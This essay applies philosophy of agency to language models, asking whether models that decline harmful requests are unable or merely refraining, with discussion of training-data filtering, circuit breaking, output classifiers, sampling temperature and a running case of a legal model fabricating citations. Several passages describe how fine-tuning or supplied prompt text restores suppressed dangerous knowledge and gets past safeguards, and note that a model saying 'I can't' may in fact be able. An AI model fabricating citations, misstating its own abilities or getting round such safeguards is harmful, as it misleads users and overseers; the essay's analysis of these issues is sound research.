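The better evidence of inability came from attempts to restore the knowledge through further training, called fine-tuning, which anyone with a copy of a model's weights can do. When developers suppress knowledge after training instead of filtering it out beforehand, several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer can usually restore it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of research papers they had tried to exclude, and the models still did poorly on the tests. For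 comparison, they tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful material. It worked well against clever prompts, but it soon stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on harmless encyclopedia text. Since fine-tuning on text about unrelated subjects restored the model's knowledge of viruses, the model almost certainly had that knowledge all along.

Alvarez says that someone who doesn't know Dutch is not exercising agency when she fails to speak it. She could take lessons, but being able to learn Dutch is different from being able to speak it. Fine-tuning a model is like giving it lessons, and the amount it needs is evidence of what it could do beforehand. If someone spoke fluent Dutch after ten minutes of lessons, we would suspect that she had learned it as a child. If she needed three years, she probably couldn't speak it before. On this view,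 a developer who says that a model is unable to do something should also say how much further training it would need to do it.

Later work has increased the training needed to restore abilities weakened by filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text from the training data and also interrupted training with steps that pushed the model away from predicting such text. Their billion-weight model needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model at predicting medical papers. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which filtering weakened larger models more than smaller ones on the excluded subject, though the largest had only 1.8 billion weights. Developers of biological models already rely on filtering. For example, Evo 2, a model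 of genomes, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus.

Filtering a model's training data does not guarantee that the model will lack the knowledge the filter was meant to remove. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that early language models sometimes acquired knowledge that seemed to be absent from their training data. Unwanted passages also often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so a filter that judges whole documents must either let some through or discard a lot of good text. A developer who has filtered the data therefore still has to test the model.

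A model without the knowledge may still be able to use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary along with each question. The filtered models did well because they could read the facts in the prompt, though they had never learned them. A search tool would also supply the facts. Models that had undergone both filtering and circuit breaking resisted this, but none of the models resisted an attacker who combined fine-tuning with a summary in the prompt. Filtering removed the ability to answer from memory but not the ability to answer from a text. Supplying the text gives the model the opportunity to use that remaining ability, so the question of whether it can refrain arises again.

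### Is a model that cannot safer than one that refrains?

In the *Hippias Minor*, Socrates argues that only an expert can lie about a subject. In his example, someone ignorant of arithmetic who tries to give a wrong answer may give the right one by accident, whereas an arithmetician can give a wrong answer every time because she knows the right one. His argument makes it less obvious that a model that cannot do harm is safer than one that can and holds back.

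Socrates then concludes that only a just person could do wrong at will. *Introduction* notes that scholars disagree about whether Plato accepted this or meant it to discredit the comparison between justice and expertise. Socrates himself says that he wavers.

The point about arithmetic applies well to dangerous knowledge. Much of the knowledge a model would need to help someone spread a disease would also help someone stop one. O'Brien and colleagues removed papers on viruses from a model's training data, and the resulting model couldn't assist a terrorist but was also less useful to a vaccine researcher. They suggest a partial remedy for developers who keep their model's weights private. Since a filtered model can still use facts that appear in its prompt, the developer could keep the dangerous facts in a separate database and connect it only for trusted users. The model's ability to use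 facts in its prompt also makes filtering a weaker safeguard when anyone can download the model.

The argument about justice has a modern counterpart. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other research teams that filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text, rather than technical facts, out of their training data. After the usual safety training, these teams' models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour than models trained on unfiltered text. The teams proposed that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour in order to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this holds for propensities, such as a tendency to produce insults or to go along with harmful requests, but not for precise technical knowledge. A model can pick up rudeness from almost any large body of text, whereas the details of a laboratory technique come from a small number of documents that a developer can find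 and remove. This conjecture fits the results so far. It suggests that a developer can prevent harm by keeping a model ignorant only where that harm depends on knowledge that is hard to come by.

Fabrication is different, because a model needs only the form of a citation to invent one, and every model trained on legal text has learned that form. Removing knowledge of the law from the firm's model would make it fabricate more, because it fabricates when it doesn't know a real decision.

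Aristotle's just person knows what injustice would involve, but her character makes it impossible for her to act unjustly. This kind of inability is an alternative to both ignorance and restraint. A model like her could explain how viruses spread but would be unable to help anyone spread them. Such a character has to be unchangeable as well as good, though. If a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training, the model doesn't have such a character, at least once other people can get hold of its weights.

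Alvarez doubts that many people have such incapacities either. Bernard Williams described moral incapacities, in which someone is morally incapable of, say, lying or betraying a partner. Alvarez replies that if a person really is unable to lie, her not lying isn't an exercise of agency, any more than her not flying unaided is. But in many of the usual examples, Alvarez argues, the person could do the thing and finds it unacceptable. Martin Luther, whom tradition credits with the words "I can do no other" at his trial before the imperial assembly in 1521, had the ability and the opportunity to recant, but chose not to because it would have gone against his conscience. Alvarez compares him to a relative who says she can't put you up for the night when she has a spare bed, meaning that having you to stay would be a great nuisance.

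Similarly, a model that replies "I can't help with that" may be able to answer. Another of Alvarez's examples suggests how to find out. A mother who rushes into a burning house to save her children seems unable to stay outside, but she would have stayed outside if someone had told her that going in would make the children more likely to die. Alvarez concludes that she was able to refrain and lacked only a motive. Likewise, if a model that "can't" explain a procedure explains it after the user claims to be a doctor, it was able to explain it before. Such a claim would not enable a model to explain a procedure it had never learned.

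The test works in only one direction, because a model that declines whatever reasons the user gives may be either ignorant or exceptionally firm. The developer would need to fine-tune it to find out which. The mother's case shows that she could stay outside a burning house when she had a reason to, but not that she could have done so while believing that her children would die without her.

An ignorant model is safer than a restrained one for a narrow class of harms, where the knowledge is rare, few honest users need it, and no search tool will supply it. This is clearest when the developer releases the weights, because restraint is then easy to remove. For most other harms, ignorance is either impossible or would deprive honest users of too much, so the developer has to rely on a model that can cause the harm but refrains, or block the harmful action.

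### Jones and Black

Blocking an agent's alternatives raises an old problem about responsibility. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt attacked the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have acted differently. In *Frankfurt cases, alternative possibilities and agency as a two-way power*, Steward (2021) discusses a version of Frankfurt's argument set at an American election. Black wants Jones to vote for Clinton and can interfere with Jones's brain. If Jones shows any sign of considering a vote for Bush, such as a blush, Black will trigger a mechanism that makes him decide to vote for Clinton and carry out the decision. Jones never considers Bush and votes for Clinton for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones seems fully responsible for his vote, though he couldn't have voted any other way.

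The case challenges both a principle about blame and the view that every action is an exercise of a two-way power. If Jones voted for Clinton and could not have refrained from doing so, his action was not an exercise of such a power.

Alvarez answers that Black cannot do what the story requires of him. He can cause events in Jones's brain, and through them movements of Jones's hand. But if Black makes Jones's finger press a button, Jones has not pressed it, and Alvarez thinks that stimulating Jones's brain is equally unlikely to amount to making him decide. On her view, an action that someone cannot avoid performing is inconsistent with the concept of acting. So if Black had stepped in, Jones would not have voted for Clinton, even though his body would have made the movements involved in voting.

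Steward agrees. Had Black intervened, no action by Jones would have taken place, so when Jones did vote, he had an alternative, which was not to perform that action. It was a poor alternative, since the ballot would have looked the same either way. John Martin Fischer, a leading defender of Frankfurt's argument, objects that alternatives this thin cannot be what makes Jones responsible. Other philosophers ask for an alternative that would have freed Jones from blame. Steward replies that this demand rests on a thought about fairness, that we shouldn't blame people for what they could not avoid. She is willing to concede that Frankfurt refuted the principle understood in that way. Her own reason for requiring an alternative is that unless Jones could have not performed the action, it was never his action, and there is nothing to hold him responsible for. She proposes replacing the old principle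 with a new one, that a person is morally responsible for what she has done only if she exercised a two-way power in doing it.

How convincing this is depends on what Black's mechanism does. If it moves Jones's hand directly, Alvarez and Steward are clearly right that Jones doesn't vote. If it instead makes Clinton's promises seem more attractive to him, so that he weighs the candidates and favors her, the result looks much more like a decision by Jones, even if Black has rigged it. Buckareff, who thinks that the balance of an agent's own wants and beliefs settles what she decides, would find it difficult to explain why this decision wasn't Jones's. Alvarez and Steward can insist that a decision with a guaranteed outcome isn't a decision, but someone who doesn't already think of action as a two-way power has little reason to agree.

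### A model behind an output filter

Many developers use an output filter, a separate program that checks a model's text and blocks some of it before it reaches users. Like Black, the filter intervenes only if the model starts to go wrong. If the model never writes anything objectionable, the filter blocks nothing, and the user gets the same text she would have got without it.

The similarity ends when the filter activates. Black's mechanism would produce a vote, and the dispute about Jones is whether that vote would be his own. A filter blocks text that the model has already written and produces no answer on the model's behalf, at most displaying a standard notice. The model has therefore already acted, and the filter only keeps the result from the user.

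An example from John Locke, which Alvarez also discusses, is a better match. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a person he longs to see, and locks the door. The man wakes up, is delighted with the company and stays, not knowing that he couldn't have left. Locke says that he stays voluntarily but isn't free to leave. In Alvarez's view, what the man does as an agent is choose to stay, and the locked door doesn't affect that choice. He could have chosen to leave, and would then have tried the door and found it locked. A model behind a filter is in a similar position, because the filter limits what reaches the user but not what the model writes. The model may write a harmless answer and never trigger the filter, or write a harmful one that the filter blocks.

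Software that forces an answer, as in the original version of the test Demir adapted, is more like Black. If Alvarez and Steward are right about Jones, we should hesitate to count such an answer as something the model did when it could have abstained.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported results for filters of this kind in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The filters made the model considerably harder to trick into giving harmful answers and refused only a small share of ordinary users' requests. But they wrongly blocked 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in a general academic test and 26 percent of those in a much harder graduate-level test. Larger filters with the same resistance to attack generally blocked fewer questions wrongly, which suggests that the smaller ones did not understand enough chemistry. Socrates' point about the arithmetician also applies to the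 guard, since a filter that cannot follow advanced chemistry can't reliably separate a dangerous question from a merely difficult one.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compared four such systems. The researchers counted the serious weaknesses testers found per thousand attempts to get harmful answers, and measured how often each system refused ordinary users in its first week of service. The version intended for large-scale use was the hardest to get past and the cheapest to run, and the researchers considered its refusal rate acceptable. Its first stage is a linear probe, a simple detector that works on the model's internal activity rather than the text. This makes it harder to say where the model ends and the filter begins. If a detector inside the model triggers the block, one could describe the block as an outside obstacle or as one part of a larger system holding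 back the rest. The second description is at least arguable on Buckareff's account of two-way powers, where opposed tendencies within one system settle what it does. But the developer attached the detector, and another developer who used the same weights without it would have a model that writes the harmful answer.

For this reason, a record of what users saw is poor evidence about the model. If a product has never shown anyone a harmful answer, its model may never write one, or it may write them every day while a filter catches them. The firm in the running example could buy a program that checks each citation against a law library and deletes those that don't exist. Its lawyers would stop seeing invented cases, which may be all they need. But to learn whether the model had ever held back a fabricated citation, the firm would have to read what the model wrote before the program deleted anything.

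## Fixed outputs and random sampling

The law firm's model has given a citation in every run so far. Suppose someone at the firm raises the model's temperature setting and asks the same question several times, and in one run the model replies that it knows of no case. This variation doesn't show that the model can refrain from giving a citation the way a cook can refrain from making an omelette, since a coin can also land either way and nobody thinks it refrains from landing heads.

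### What fixes an answer

A language model's output depends only on its weights, the prompt, how the computer carries out the calculation, and a number called the seed.

A language model calculates a score for each possible next word from its weights and the prompt, which includes the conversation so far and any standing instructions the developer has placed before it. Computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add the numbers. That order can vary with the software, the hardware, and even how many other requests the computer is handling. The same weights and prompt can therefore produce slightly different scores on two systems, or on one system at different times. When two words have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which word comes next, and with it the rest of the answer.

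The seed matters when the software samples. Computers usually get their random numbers from a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers with no obvious pattern. The same seed always produces the same sequence. To pick between a word with a probability of 27 percent and one with 73 percent, the software takes the next number in the sequence, which lies between 0 and 1. It picks the first word if the number is below 0.27 and the second word otherwise.

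A language model gives the same answer, word for word, if its weights, prompt, random numbers and arithmetic are all the same. Using the same weights, prompt, software and seed does not guarantee this, because the computer may still add numbers in a different order. But users see varied answers mainly because the software normally starts each run from a new seed.

### What the temperature setting does

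The software turns scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax. If the possible continuations have scores s₁, s₂ and so on, and T is the temperature, the probability of continuation i is

P(i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / [exp(s₁ / T) + exp(s₂ / T) + …]

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that the firm's model has only two continuations open to it when the lawyer asks for a case. "Fabricate" has a score of 2 and "withhold" has a score of 1. (A real model has many thousands of possible next words, and the difference between the two replies may emerge over several of them, but the principle is the same.) At a temperature of 1, exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, so the probability of withholding is 2.72 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 27 percent. Other temperatures give other results:

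| Temperature | Fabricate | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 62% | 38% |

At a temperature of exactly 0, the formula would divide by zero, so software instead picks the continuation with the highest score. At very high temperatures, both probabilities approach 50 percent, but withholding never becomes the more likely reply. The temperature also affects what a tester sees. At 0.5, someone who asks the question ten times has a 28 percent chance of getting ten fabrications.

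At a temperature of 0 the model never withholds, and at 1 it withholds about a quarter of the time, so in one sense raising the temperature gives it a new possibility. But the two scores are the same at every setting. We could call the temperature an opportunity, since it is external to the weights, as eggs are external to a cook. It is an odd opportunity, though, because eggs let a cook use her skill, while a higher temperature only makes the software pick low-scoring words more often.

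Changing the prompt works differently. Suppose an instruction not to guess raises the score for withholding from 1 to 3. The model then withholds 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and always at 0. Something in the model has responded to the instruction, and no temperature setting could have had the same effect. If the firm wants to know whether its model has an ability to withhold, the scores are better evidence than the variety of its answers.

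### Radium

The seed makes the variation in a model's answers less than fully random. A developer could change this by connecting the computer to a detector beside a piece of radium and using the timing of the radioactive decay in place of the generator's numbers. Physicists widely think that nothing fixes in advance when a given atom will decay. If they are right, a complete description of the world just before the model answers would leave open which answer it gives.

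In the online discussion *AI doesn't have free will*, one participant argues that an AI's inputs, weights and any random numbers completely determine its output. Another asks whether free will could emerge from the randomness. Steward's work on two-way powers gives a reason to doubt that it could.

In *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, Steward rejects a view she accepted in her 2012 book, that radium has a two-way power to emit or not emit a particle at a given moment. She argues that radium has the general power to emit radiation, but if an atom happens to emit a particle at noon, it does not follow that at noon it had the power to emit one at noon.

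Steward compares the radium with a bowl of water. The water has the power at noon to dissolve salt at noon, even though it is lifeless and makes no choice, because we can bring this about by adding salt. There is nothing we can add to the radium to make it emit at noon. The emission does not depend on the radium's circumstances, or on any property that the radium has at noon and lacked a minute earlier, so she sees no reason to credit the radium with the emission happening then. She finds it even odder to say that an atom that does not decay at noon must have had the power, at noon, not to decay. An event that happened must have been possible, but it does not follow that the thing that did it had the power, at that time, to do it then.

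She adds in a note that radium can still settle things, in the sense that its decay resolves an open question, but it has no two-way power over the matter. Carr makes a related point about the alpha particle that a radium atom emits. The atom might not have emitted the particle, but it could not refrain from emitting it, and the particle could not refrain from being emitted.

On Steward's view, nothing beforehand guarantees what a free agent does, so we have no sure way to make someone stand up at noon. If the lack of a reliable trigger were enough to deny radium a power, it would threaten to deny people one too. Steward therefore has to rely on the other half of her argument, that the emission does not depend on the radium's state at the time. Whether a person stands up at noon does depend on her state then, including what she sees and wants, even if these things do not make it inevitable.

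The model with the radium detector falls between the two cases. Its 27 percent chance of withholding depends on its weights and the prompt, and an instruction can raise it. But radium also has a characteristic rate of decay. Given that chance, whether the model withholds on a particular run depends only on the detector, and the model contributes no more to the outcome than radium does to the timing of its decay. Counting the detector as part of the model does not change this, because an atom's decay happens inside the atom and is still not something the atom does or refrains from doing.

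### Holding everything fixed

Determinism is the thesis that the laws of nature and the past together fix everything that happens. Incompatibilists think determinism would rule out two-way powers, and compatibilists disagree.

Steward is an incompatibilist because she thinks a two-way power requires the outcome to remain open even when every prior condition is fixed. The ordinary model does not meet this requirement, because its weights, the prompt, the seed and the way the computer carries out the calculation together allow only one answer. Adding the radium detector makes two answers possible but, if Steward is right, gives the model no power over which one occurs.

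Incompatibilists also hold that an agent can act against both her strongest desire and her judgement about what would be best. If the firm's legal assistant had this two-way power, it could fabricate even with excellent training and the clearest instructions. A developer who wants a guarantee against fabrication therefore wants a model without this power.

A compatibilist accepts that if an agent's circumstances fix what she will do, she cannot do otherwise in exactly those circumstances. But the agent may have the power to do otherwise in a less specific sense that leaves out some details of her situation. In this sense, the firm's model may be able to withhold a citation even at temperature 0. Suppose it fabricates one when the lawyer writes "Find me a case" and withholds one when she writes "Is there a case?". If we describe the situation only as "a lawyer asks for a case", both replies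 are possible.

Salt dissolves in fresh water but not in water already saturated with salt. If we describe the situation only as "salt in water", both results are possible, yet salt has no two-way power. Compatibilists therefore need the detail left out of the description to belong to the agent in the right way. Some say it is the agent's predominant desire, the one stronger than any desire to do something incompatible with it. The small difference in the lawyer's wording does not look like a difference in what the model wants, so the compatibilist still has to find something in the model that could fill this role.

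### Alvarez between the two sides

*Agency and Two-way Powers* does not take sides on determinism. Alvarez considers the objection that acting cannot require a power that determinism would rule out, because we know that people act but do not know whether determinism is true. One possible reply is that if action does require such a power, determinism must be false, because we know that people act. She notes that this would let philosophers refute determinism without doing any physics, which many people will find hard to accept. The other possible reply is that two-way powers are compatible with determinism. She says she does not need to choose between these replies, because together they show that the objection is inconclusive.

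However, she rejects some forms of compatibilism. On conditional accounts, an agent can act differently if she would do so were some condition met. Alvarez objects that the agent may have no control over whether the condition is met, in which case the agent's power is in effect one-way. For example, the firm's model would withhold the citation if told not to guess, but the lawyer decides whether to tell it that. Similarly, salt would stay dry if somebody kept it out of the water.

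The compatibilists she prefers distinguish what is possible for a physical system from what is possible for an agent. They argue that the laws of physics may leave only one future for a person's body while both courses of action remain open to that person as an agent.

Alvarez also mentions the worry that if a person's motives do not make her action necessary, the action is a matter of chance. She replies that it may instead be a matter of choice. We know a language model's whole procedure, so we can check whether it leaves room for choice. The weights and the prompt determine the scores, apart from tiny differences in rounding, and sampling with a random number determines whatever the scores leave open. Nothing else affects the output, so if the model chooses at all, it must do so in calculating the scores, which the weights and the prompt fix. A compatibilist can accept this, since she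 thinks that a choice may have causes that determine it, but an incompatibilist can't.

### List's three conditions

All this assumes that a model might be the sort of thing that chooses. The philosopher Christian List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that some AI systems may be, and sets out three conditions for free will:

1. Intentional agency: the system pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
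2. Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has different courses of action to choose from.
3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List tests whether a system meets them by asking whether the best explanation of its behaviour assumes that it does. He takes this method from Daniel Dennett, who thought that a system has beliefs and goals if we can usefully predict its behaviour by treating it as though it had them. List does not have to go that far. He suggests that a successful explanation may be evidence of a real capacity, as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but is not the ability itself.

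He argues that we already explain many AI systems by their goals. The second condition then follows, because when we explain something as the act of an agent with goals, we assume that the agent had options. For example, we ask why a self-driving car went through the junction instead of stopping, and we can also ask why the firm's model cited a case instead of admitting that it had none.

But that question has more than one kind of answer. Kalai and colleagues' finding about tests that reward guessing could mean that the model guesses because it aims at high scores. It could equally mean that training made guesses more probable, an explanation that doesn't refer to the model's aims. This second explanation doesn't assume that the model had options, just as explaining a river's course by the shape of the land doesn't assume that the river had any.

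List also responds to the point that the conditions before a model replies fix its reply. He distinguishes a system's micro-state, such as the exact settings of all its circuits, from its macro-state, the coarser description we use when we talk about an agent. Many micro-states belong to the same macro-state. Suppose the firm's model is in the macro-state "asked for a case on leases, with no real decision to give". In some of the corresponding micro-states it fabricates a case, and in others it refrains from doing so. Each micro-state leads to a single outcome, but the macro-state is compatible with both, and List thinks free will concerns possibilities at this higher level.

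This cannot be enough, since the same is true of a tossed coin. The macro-state "someone has tossed the coin" allows both heads and tails, even if physics fixes how it will land. The difference must lie in his other two conditions, of which causal control is harder for a model that samples. Causal control requires that a state such as an intention make a systematic difference to the action, so that the system would not act that way without the state and, in similar circumstances, would act that way with it. At a temperature of 1, the model in the worked example withholds 27 times in a hundred whatever state it is in when the lawyer asks, as long as the scores stay the same. Its states control the odds but not which reply it gives. At a temperature close to 0, the reply follows the scores strictly, so the control is better. Raising the temperature therefore makes the model a weaker candidate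 for free will on this account, although it seemed at first to give the model more freedom.

### The chess computer

List sees a risk that his conditions for free will include too much. A chess program examines the legal moves and plays the one its scoring rule ranks highest, so we could describe it as choosing. But we could describe it equally well, without mentioning choice, as a fixed rule that leads from each position to the next. He therefore attributes free will to a system only when treating it as a chooser explains it better than not doing so, and he does not attribute it to chess computers or thermostats.

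Apart from differences in rounding, a language model is also a fixed rule that maps a prompt and a random seed to an answer, but the rule is too complicated for anyone to use as an explanation. According to List, if an AI system is so complex that we cannot in practice explain it without referring to goals and choices, the case for its free will resembles the case for ours.

If researchers learned to predict from a model's internal activity exactly when it would fabricate, the model would come to resemble the chess computer, although nothing in it had changed. List can consistently say that this discovery would show that the model had never had free will, since he can treat explanations as evidence. But his conclusion about present models is then provisional, and he has to explain why a complete neuroscience would not show the same about people. He answers that a correct description of someone's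 neurons does not make it wrong to say that she voted for a reason, whereas the chess computer lacks free will because a description without reasons is enough to explain what it does.

### Maier and Martela

List names John Maier's 2023 essay *Artificial Intelligence and Free Will* as the closest precursor of his argument. Maier counts an agent as having free will if it regularly faces several options and really chooses among them. He builds on Steward's view of animals. A dolphin that can reach the same place by several routes settles which one it takes, whereas a rock rolling down a hill settles nothing. Maier thinks a sufficiently sophisticated AI may be more like the dolphin.

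Maier sets a higher standard than Dennett does. Describing a marionette as choosing may be useful, but it is false, and Maier asks whether an AI really does choose. His evidence is that advanced systems appear to consider options and select one, as a person does in a game of chess. He calls the argument defeasible, meaning that further evidence could overturn it. But the argument relies on appearances, and the firm's model would appear to have considered the law whether or not it had a real case to cite.

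Several of his replies to objections are more convincing. Some people say that an AI cannot be free because it lacks a body, and he points out that the acts it is most likely to do freely are verbal, such as giving one answer rather than another. Others say that an AI only does what its programmers made it do. That is true of a pocket calculator, which has to answer 8 to 4 + 4, but not in the same way of a system that has learned from vast amounts of data. If such learning counts as programming, human brains may be programmed too.

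Maier also observes that a language model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so it is not deterministic in the computer scientist's sense, in which the same input always yields the same output. The answers vary mainly because the input users see does not include the random seed. Maier uses this point to answer an objection, not as evidence of free will. He is right to do so, since a marionette controlled by a roulette wheel would also be unpredictable.

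Frank Martela, a philosopher at Aalto University in Finland, published a similar argument in 2025. He relies on Dennett and List and discusses two systems that combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to act. Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* identifies them as Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an assassin drone that Martela made up. He claims that the only workable way to explain what they do is to suppose that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. He calls this functional free will. He does not claim that the systems are conscious or that their intentions change the course of physical events.

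Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that Martela thinks his conclusion applies broadly to current agents that use language models. The evidence for this is uneven. We can use an imaginary drone to work out what we would say about such a machine, but not whether one exists. Voyager is a better case, because it sets itself goals and revises its plans over time. The firm's model answers one question and stops, so there is much less behaviour to explain by supposing that it has free will.

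### Is the model an agent at all?

How much the firm's model resembles an agent depends partly on what we expect of an agent. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* treats agency as a matter of degree along five dimensions: having goals, acting without someone else's prompting, affecting the world directly, planning ahead, and acting for reasons. He thinks we can best predict a sufficiently complex language model by assuming its goal is accurate text prediction. That goal would explain fabrication very well, since an invented citation is often the likeliest continuation of a legal answer. But a chatbot that only replies to prompts scores badly on acting unprompted, and one that only produces text has no direct effect on the world, because a person has to read the text and act on it. List replies to the point about prompts by comparing such a system to a hibernating animal, which is still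 an agent when it is awake. A model that could file court documents by itself would also score better on affecting the world directly.

In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Maud van Lier argues for a narrower definition of an agent than the one common in AI research. She defines an agent as something that things can be up to, and she questions whether language models qualify.

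Steward thinks they do not. She no longer attributes two-way powers to radium, and says that we attribute them only to living things. In The Philosophers' Magazine, she writes that agency evolved in creatures that have several competing goals and must use what they perceive to decide how to spend their time and effort. One of her examples is Portia, a jumping spider that hunts other spiders. One Portia failed to lure its prey to the edge of a web, disappeared for about an hour, then reappeared on a rock above the web and swung down on a thread.

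These remarks explain why animals would have come to have two-way powers, but they do not show that nothing else could. A machine might also have competing goals and have to act on incomplete information. Steward presents the idea that life brought a new kind of power into the world as one worth exploring, and she concedes that the contrast between living and lifeless things might exist only in our way of thinking. Her restriction of two-way powers to living things is therefore open to challenge. Even without that restriction, digital models would fail her other requirement, that the outcome be open with every prior condition fixed and that the agent settle it.

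The table applies these positions to the lawyer who asked for a case and got an invented one.

| Position | Could the model have withheld the citation? | Would a higher temperature matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Steward | No. It is not a living thing, and with every prior condition fixed only one reply was possible. | No. Even a truly random draw would be like the decay of radium. |
| Compatibilists who give the deciding role to desire | Yes, if something in the model plays the part of a desire and a different one would have led it to withhold. | No. The difference has to come from what the model wants. |
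| Alvarez, whose account covers only human beings | Only if it was up to the model. It is not enough that it would have withheld on being told not to guess. | No. Chance is not choice. |
| List | Yes, if we explain its replies better by treating it as choosing between them than in any other way. | It would weaken the model's control over its reply. |
| Maier | Probably, if the model is advanced enough and really does choose, as it appears to. | It would only help to answer the objection that a program must always give the same reply. |
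| Martela | Yes, in a functional sense, if we cannot understand or predict the model without supposing that it has alternatives. | No. What matters is whether goals and intentions explain the reply. |

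## The test "it would refrain if it tried"

People who ask whether the firm's model could have withheld the citation often mean to ask whether it would have done so if it had tried. The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed an analysis along these lines in 1912, for the sense of "can" that matters to free will. In his version, a person can do something if she would do it on choosing to. Critics objected that people do some things without choosing to beforehand, and by the 1960s several defenders of the idea had replaced "choose" with "try". That gives the simple conditional analysis:

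S can do X if and only if S would do X if S tried to do X.

Trying has the advantage that it need not be a separate event before the action. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) treats as typical an account on which someone trying to open a door intentionally does whatever she thinks she has to do for it to open. If it opens, her trying to open it and her opening it are the same action described in two ways.

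### Harding and Sharadin's version for models

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the analysis to language models. Roughly, a model can do X when it would reliably succeed at X if it tried. More exactly, across many requests that call for X, the model must reliably do X when the best explanation of its output is that it aims at X. This needs to hold only under some set of background conditions, such as a particular prompt wording and temperature setting.

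The word "reliably" excludes luck. A program that picked every word at random might occasionally produce any given correct answer, but it would have hardly any abilities. The clause about aims excludes coincidence. Suppose a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57", then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, and the model answers 57. The answer is correct, but the model did not get it by adding the numbers.

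Harding and Sharadin vary the prompt to find out what an output aims at. If the model is adding, its answer should change when the tester replaces 23 with 24, and stay the same when she writes "plus" instead of "+". They call this "trying" for convenience and leave open whether it really is trying.

For refraining, the clause about aims matters even more. Without it, a model could refrain from citing cases if there were any prompt at all on which it reliably cited none, and a request to correct the grammar of a letter would do. With the clause, and with "refrain from A" in place of X, the definition becomes:

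A model can refrain from A if and only if, under some background conditions, it reliably refrains from A across many requests when the best explanation of its output is that it aims to refrain.

The definition's use of "refrain" is a problem because refraining already means leaving A out as an alternative to doing it, which is part of what we wanted to explain. In practice, a tester would count an attempt as successful if A did not appear, so I read the definition that way.

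Varying the prompt still works as a test of whether a model is trying to refrain. Suppose the lawyer adds "Do not guess" to her question and the model replies, "I know of no case." If the model is trying to hold back an invented citation, its reply should change when she pastes a relevant decision into the prompt and stay the same when she only rephrases the question. A model that gave this reply whatever she wrote would not be trying to hold anything back.

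### A model that could not do it anyway

Suppose A is explaining a laboratory technique that the model never learned because its developers filtered it out of the training text. When a user asks for the explanation, the model produces a confused paragraph that explains nothing. When a user forbids the explanation, the model replies that it will not give one. It is then trying to withhold the explanation, and it gives none, so it passes the test.

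A system that cannot do A would pass the test every time, just as someone who knows no Dutch succeeds whenever she tries not to speak it. The obvious fix is to require the ability to do A as well, as Alvarez does when she says that a two-way power needs both the ability and the opportunity to do A and to refrain. We then have to apply the conditional analysis twice, once to doing A and once to refraining.

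### When a prohibition backfires

In 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and three colleagues published an experiment in which people spoke their thoughts aloud for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and rang a bell whenever they thought of one. They couldn't keep the bear out of their minds. When the researchers then asked them to think about it for five minutes, they thought of it more than people who had been asked to think about it from the start. In a second experiment, this effect was smaller when the researchers gave people one particular thought to use as a distraction.

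Wegner proposed that keeping a thought out requires a process that watches for it, and that the watching keeps the thought active. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) applies this to language models instructed not to reveal an answer. It suggests that such a model keeps a representation of the answer to check its words against, and that this pulls the text towards the answer. Its remedy resembles Wegner's use of distraction because it gives the model a plan to follow instead of a prohibition.

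If something similar happens in language models, an instruction to avoid A may make A more likely, even though the model rarely does A when nobody mentions it. Rana (2026, *Semantic Gravity Wells*) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, using 2,500 prompts that each had one natural one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Each prompt asked for a one-word answer, with or without an instruction not to use the natural one. Rana measured the probability of the natural answer without the prohibition, then sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the prohibition.

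| Probability of the word without the prohibition | Number of prompts | Answers that used the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 1,004 | 5% |
| 20% to 40% | 165 | 14% |
| 40% to 60% | 146 | 21% |
| 60% to 80% | 282 | 22% |
| 80% or more | 903 | 44% |

In 624 prompts, the forbidden word was still the model's top answer. The prohibition backfired in 27 percent of these failures, raising the word's probability. In the rest, it lowered the probability too little or barely changed it. The prohibition also raised the word's probability in 13 percent of the prompts where the model complied.

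The prompts in the top row of the table come closest to the white bear case, because the model was unlikely to use the word unprompted. In 62 of these 1,004 prompts, the word became the model's top answer after the prompt forbade it, and its probability rose by an average of 41 percentage points. That rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because a word that starts below 20 percent and becomes the top answer must nearly always have gained probability. In the other 942 prompts, the prohibition lowered the word's probability by an average of two points. Across all 1,004 prompts, the prohibition made almost no difference on average.

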